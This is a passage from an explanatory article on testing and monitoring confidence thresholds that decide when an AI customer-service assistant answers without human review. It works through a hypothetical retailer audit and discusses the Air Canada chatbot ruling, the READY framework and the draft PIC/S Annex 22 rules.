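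Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that the correct policy was on a page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

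The case did not address confidence gates. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, points out that it may not have used AI. The decision therefore leaves open whether a well-tested gate would count as reasonable care. It suggests that adding a link to the right page doesn't protect a company whose assistant gives the wrong answer.

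The award also gives a rough cost for one wrong refund answer. If a review cost C$20, the cost rule would put the threshold at about 0.975. But most customers might never bring a claim this small. If only one in ten did, the company's expected cost per error would fall to about C$81 and its threshold to 0.75, while the customers' losses stayed the same. A company that counts only the claims it pays will release more wrong answers than one that also counts its customers' losses.

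## What to check before relying on a gate

Suppose the electronics retailer wants its assistant to answer customers directly and will accept errors in at most 5% of the released answers. It has 1,000 questions drawn at random from recent enquiries, with the assistant's draft answer to each. These figures are invented, but a company could run the same audit on any tool that answers from retrieved documents.

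### Deciding what counts as an error

The retailer has to decide what counts as an error before anyone grades the answers. For example, a reply about opened headphones that leaves out the exception for in-ear models could cost a customer a refund, so the retailer counts it as wrong.

Answers that go beyond the documents also need a rule. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that was asked how much a company raised in December 2018. The system replied that the company had raised nothing, but the documents didn't mention fundraising, so it should have said that it couldn't answer.

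Two employees grade every answer without seeing its confidence score, and a third settles disagreements. They mark 860 answers right and 140 wrong. If the first two had disagreed on 10% of the answers, the definition would have been too vague to support a 5% target.

The retailer would also like an automatic grader for later checks, so it compares one with the employees' labels. The grader catches 112 of the 140 errors (80%) and wrongly rejects 34 of the 860 right answers (4%). It agrees with the employees 93.8% of the time, which sounds good enough. But if 3% of released answers were wrong, it would report an error rate of

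$$0.03 \times 0.80 + 0.97 \times 0.04 = 0.063.$$

With this grader, a gate that met its target would seem to miss it, and most of the answers marked wrong would be correct. The retailer can use the grader to pick out answers for people to check, but not to measure the error rate.

It then splits the questions at random into a development half and a test half. Each happens to contain 70 wrong answers. Nobody looks at the test half until the threshold is final.

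### Looking at the scores

The assistant's stated confidence takes only six values in the development half, and 390 of the 500 answers (78%) have the highest, 0.95. Of those 390 answers, 43 are wrong. The strictest gate that releases any answers would have an error rate of 11%, so no threshold can meet the target.

Sun et al. (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, use the term "deployment property" for anything besides expected accuracy that determines whether a score is usable in practice. One such property is the number of distinct values a score can take, since six values allow only six gates. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) recommends checking whether a score carries information about individual questions before using it for abstention. On the one benchmark it used, models that passed such a check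 gained accuracy from selective answering, while those that failed gained nothing or got worse.

The retailer switches to P(True), the score calculated from the probabilities the model gives "true" and "false" when it judges its own answer. Nearly every answer now has a different score. A new score needs its own test because a score that works on some tasks can fail on others. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tried a replacement score on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. At 50% coverage, accuracy rose on five tasks, from 54% to 69% in the best case, but on a sixth it fell from 59% to 55.5%.

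These are the retailer's results with P(True) on the development half:

| Score band | Answers | Average score | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 180 | 0.99 | 98.9% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 130 | 0.97 | 95.4% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 90 | 0.93 | 81.1% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 60 | 0.86 | 65.0% |
| Below 0.80 | 40 | 0.65 | 40.0% |

Accuracy falls steadily as confidence falls, so the score ranks the answers well. It also overstates accuracy, especially below 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 would release 400 answers, 25 of them wrong (6.3%). If accuracy had been about the same in every band, the retailer would have needed yet another score. Small irregularities in the trend would mean little, because the margin of error for a band of 40 answers is about 15 percentage points.

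### Testing the threshold on new questions

The lowest threshold that meets the target on the development half is 0.92, which releases 365 answers, 18 of them wrong (4.9%). But the retailer wants to be 95% sure the true error rate is below 5%. If the test half gave the same result, the upper limit from the binomial formula would be 7.2%, and the gate would fail.

The retailer therefore leaves a margin and chooses a threshold of 0.95, which releases 310 development answers with 8 errors. On the test half, this threshold releases 300 answers, again with 8 errors. The error rate is 2.7%, with an upper limit of 4.8%, so the gate passes. Coverage is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. Staff would have to handle the other 200 questions, although 138 of the withheld drafts were right.

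If the gate had failed, the retailer would have needed fresh questions to test another threshold.

### Topics and serious errors

The overall result hides large differences between topics in the test half:

| Topic | Questions | Wrong drafts | Released | Released errors | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and delivery | 220 | 11 | 165 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Product features | 130 | 15 | 80 | 2 | 7.7% |
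| Returns and refunds | 120 | 34 | 50 | 4 | 17.4% |
| Battery safety and recalls | 30 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 65.7% |

Only the first topic meets the 5% target on its own. Returns look worse than the target, with 8% of released answers wrong. Product features have too few answers to tell, and safety has hardly any evidence. An audit can also miss a weakness if its groupings don't reveal it. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes this point about its own calibration audit, which detects only errors that its chosen features represent. The retailer should therefore also try other groupings, such as language or the age of the help page.

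Next, the employees mark which errors are serious, meaning that the customer could lose money or get hurt. They find 15 among the 70. The gate withheld 62 of the 70 errors (89%), but only 10 of the 15 serious ones (67%). *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation, suggests that auditors ask for the deployer's declared classes of failure and the budget for each. A budget of, say, one serious error per 1,000 released answers would show that the 5% target is not enough here.

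### Comparing the gate with simpler rules

Releasing 300 of the 500 test answers at random would let through about 42 errors. The gate let through 8, so the score helps. But some of this benefit comes from favouring easy topics, which the retailer could do without a confidence score.

A simple rule with the same coverage as the gate would release all 220 answers about opening hours and delivery, plus 80 randomly chosen answers about product features, and let through about 20 errors. The topic list alone therefore avoids 22 of the 34 errors that the gate avoids, and the score accounts for the other 12. If the gate had also let through 20 errors, the retailer could have dropped the score and used the list. A gate can do poorly in such a comparison, as some of the models that read brain scans did.

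### Changing the documents

The retailer now takes 100 development questions whose answers the gate released correctly and changes the documents that support those answers. It does this three times, starting from the original documents each time.

| Change | Average score | Wrong answers | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Supporting page removed | 0.74 | 70 | 6 |
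| Contradictory page added | 0.96 | 35 | 26 |
| Current page replaced by an outdated one | 0.98 | 92 | 88 |

When the supporting page is missing, the scores fall and the gate withholds most of the wrong answers. Contradictory pages barely lower the scores, so the retailer needs a separate check that escalates conflicts. The outdated pages don't lower the scores, so the retailer has to find and remove them itself.

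Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, give an idea of how much these changes can matter. They turned questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU into short reference articles, then had a language model write damaged versions. Five models answered 700 questions with five retrieved passages each. These are the averages over three levels of severity for three of the models:

| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
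|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Wrong answer in place of the right one | 74.7% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Useful content replaced with related filler | 99.3% | 99.0% | 94.0% |

The three models are almost equally accurate with clean documents, so testing with those can't identify which model is safest when a page is wrong. Testing without documents can't either, since Qwen did better than Opus there but far worse with false documents. Making the false answer more or less plausible changed accuracy by at most 4 points. The models did much better when true and false versions were mixed, scoring from 74.7% to 95.0% across all five. A retailer should therefore test each kind of damage separately as well as the usual mixture.

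Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results don't show whether a gate would have withheld the errors. Their filler pages are also a poor test of missing evidence. Llama scored 94.0% with the filler and 42.3% without documents, which suggests that many of the filler pages still revealed the answer. A removal test should include a check that no other page contains the answer.

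The retailer also has to read the withheld drafts, because abstaining doesn't prove that the model detected the bad page. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that abstention rose as more of the retrieved text was corrupted. But 57.6% of the answers that adopted the false content also counted as abstentions, and merely irrelevant text led to abstention every time.

### Choosing a remedy

If scores are too high but still rank answers well, as in the P(True) table, the gate needs either rescaled scores or a threshold chosen from labelled answers. If the retailer replaced each score with the accuracy of its band, a threshold of 0.90 would release 310 development answers instead of 400.

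Flat confidence, like the assistant's stated confidence, takes a different score, such as P(True), agreement among samples or a trained scorer.

If no score works for every topic, the retailer can use the gate on fewer topics. Without returns and safety questions, the gate would have released 245 test answers with 3 errors, a rate of 1.2%. Coverage would have fallen from 60% to 49%, and staff would have had to answer every question on the two excluded topics. Because the retailer chose which topics to exclude after seeing the test results, it needs new questions to confirm the lower error rate.

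If even the easiest topics miss the target, the retailer shouldn't rely on the gate, and employees should review every answer. The assistant may still save them time by drafting replies.

### Before and after launch

The retailer first runs the gate for two weeks without sending customers any of the model's drafts. Employees answer every question as usual, without seeing the drafts, while the system records each draft, its score and whether the gate would have released it.

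The share of questions a gate releases can be a warning sign even before anyone grades the answers. Suppose the gate would have released 47% of 2,000 live questions, well below the interval of 56% to 64% from the test. The live questions must differ from the labelled ones, perhaps because a new product has just come out. Employees then grade a random sample of the drafts the gate would have released, to see whether the error rate has changed too.

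After launch, the retailer keeps grading a random sample of released answers, for example 60 a week. At the tested error rate of 2.7%, five or more errors would turn up in only about 2% of weeks, so five is a reasonable alarm level. If the true rate rose to 8%, the alarm would go off in about half the weeks. At that rate, with 3,000 answers released a week, an average of about 450 wrong answers would reach customers before the first alarm. The retailer could shorten the delay by grading more answers or by sampling the riskiest topics more heavily.

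The gate needs a new test whenever the model, prompt or search system changes. *SIRF* (2026), which describes an industrial system for screening content, fits thresholds to each model separately and never transfers them between models. The retailer's help pages change too often for a full audit each time, but the retailer can record which labelled questions depend on each page. When a page changes, it can update the correct answers to those questions and rerun them.

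### The READY framework

In *READY or Not* (September 2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI and two universities turned much of this audit into a formal procedure called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). It applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but the case they tested uses an ordinary confidence gate.

READY requires the deployer to define success and set a reliability target before testing. Success can require more than a correct answer, such as citing the right evidence. The deployer picks the cheapest rule that meets the target on development cases, freezes it, and tests it on separate cases. The rule qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability is at least the target.

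Reliability here covers the whole system, including the people. With coverage $c$, a share $a$ of released answers that are right, and a share $h$ of escalated cases that reviewers get right, it is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h.$$

If the retailer's employees answer 95% of escalated questions correctly, the system's reliability is $0.6 \times 0.973 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.964$.

READY doesn't require calibrated scores, because the threshold uses only their order and the final test counts only right and wrong outcomes.

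Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The gate used each system's stated confidence. They chose thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half, with a reliability target of 76%. The error rates below for released answers are calculated from the published figures.

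| System | Accuracy without review | Sent to review | Released error rate | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 16% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 22% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 28% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 25% | Did not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | None released | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores took only five distinct values, and the only way to meet the target with them was to send every case to a person. Even the system with the most varied scores had only 36 distinct values.

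The GLM-5.2 result shows why a margin is useful. Its threshold, like the others, had to reach 81% on the development cases, five points above the 76% target. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower limit was 72.5%. Across all the targets tested, 95% of the rules qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

A qualified system can still release many errors. About one in six of Sonnet 5's released answers was wrong, and GPT-5.6 Luna's released answers were hardly more accurate than its answers overall. Luna qualified mainly because the calculation used an assumed reviewer accuracy of 90% on escalated cases. Nobody measured that accuracy, and Luna would not qualify if it were 88%. A deployer who wants to limit the errors that users see should set a separate accuracy target for released answers.

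Under the READY framework, the deployer can recalculate from saved results if only the target or the cost of a review changes. If the definition of success changes, the deployer can regrade the saved runs, provided they contain everything the new definition needs. A material change to the system or the kind of cases requires new runs. READY does not specify how to design monitoring after launch.

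### Official requirements for medicine factories

*Annex 22*, from the international association of medicines inspectorates PIC/S, contains similar requirements for the manufacture of medicines. It is a draft addition to the European rules on good manufacturing practice, published for consultation in July 2025.

The draft requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria before testing and to verify the test labels, for instance by having several experts check them independently. Test cases must represent all relevant subgroups, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. Developers must not have access to the test data, and the manufacturer must record how often it has used the data. The model also has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how well that process works. For the retailer, this would mean measuring how often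 its employees give wrong answers.

PIC/S says the system should, where applicable, log a confidence score for each prediction during testing. It also says models should have a threshold that ensures they make predictions only when suitable, and that the manufacturer should consider marking cases with very low scores as "undecided". After launch, the manufacturer must monitor performance and changes in the incoming data. It must also assess whether any change to the model, system or process requires retesting, and justify any decision not to retest.

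The draft says that manufacturers should not use language models where they could directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In less critical uses, it says that qualified staff must make sure the outputs are suitable, so a gate that sends answers out unchecked would not satisfy the draft even in those uses.

The final rules may differ from the draft. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency reported about 1,300 public comments on the draft and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). The agency is reconsidering the exclusion of language models, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a news page about an EMA workshop in June and July 2026.
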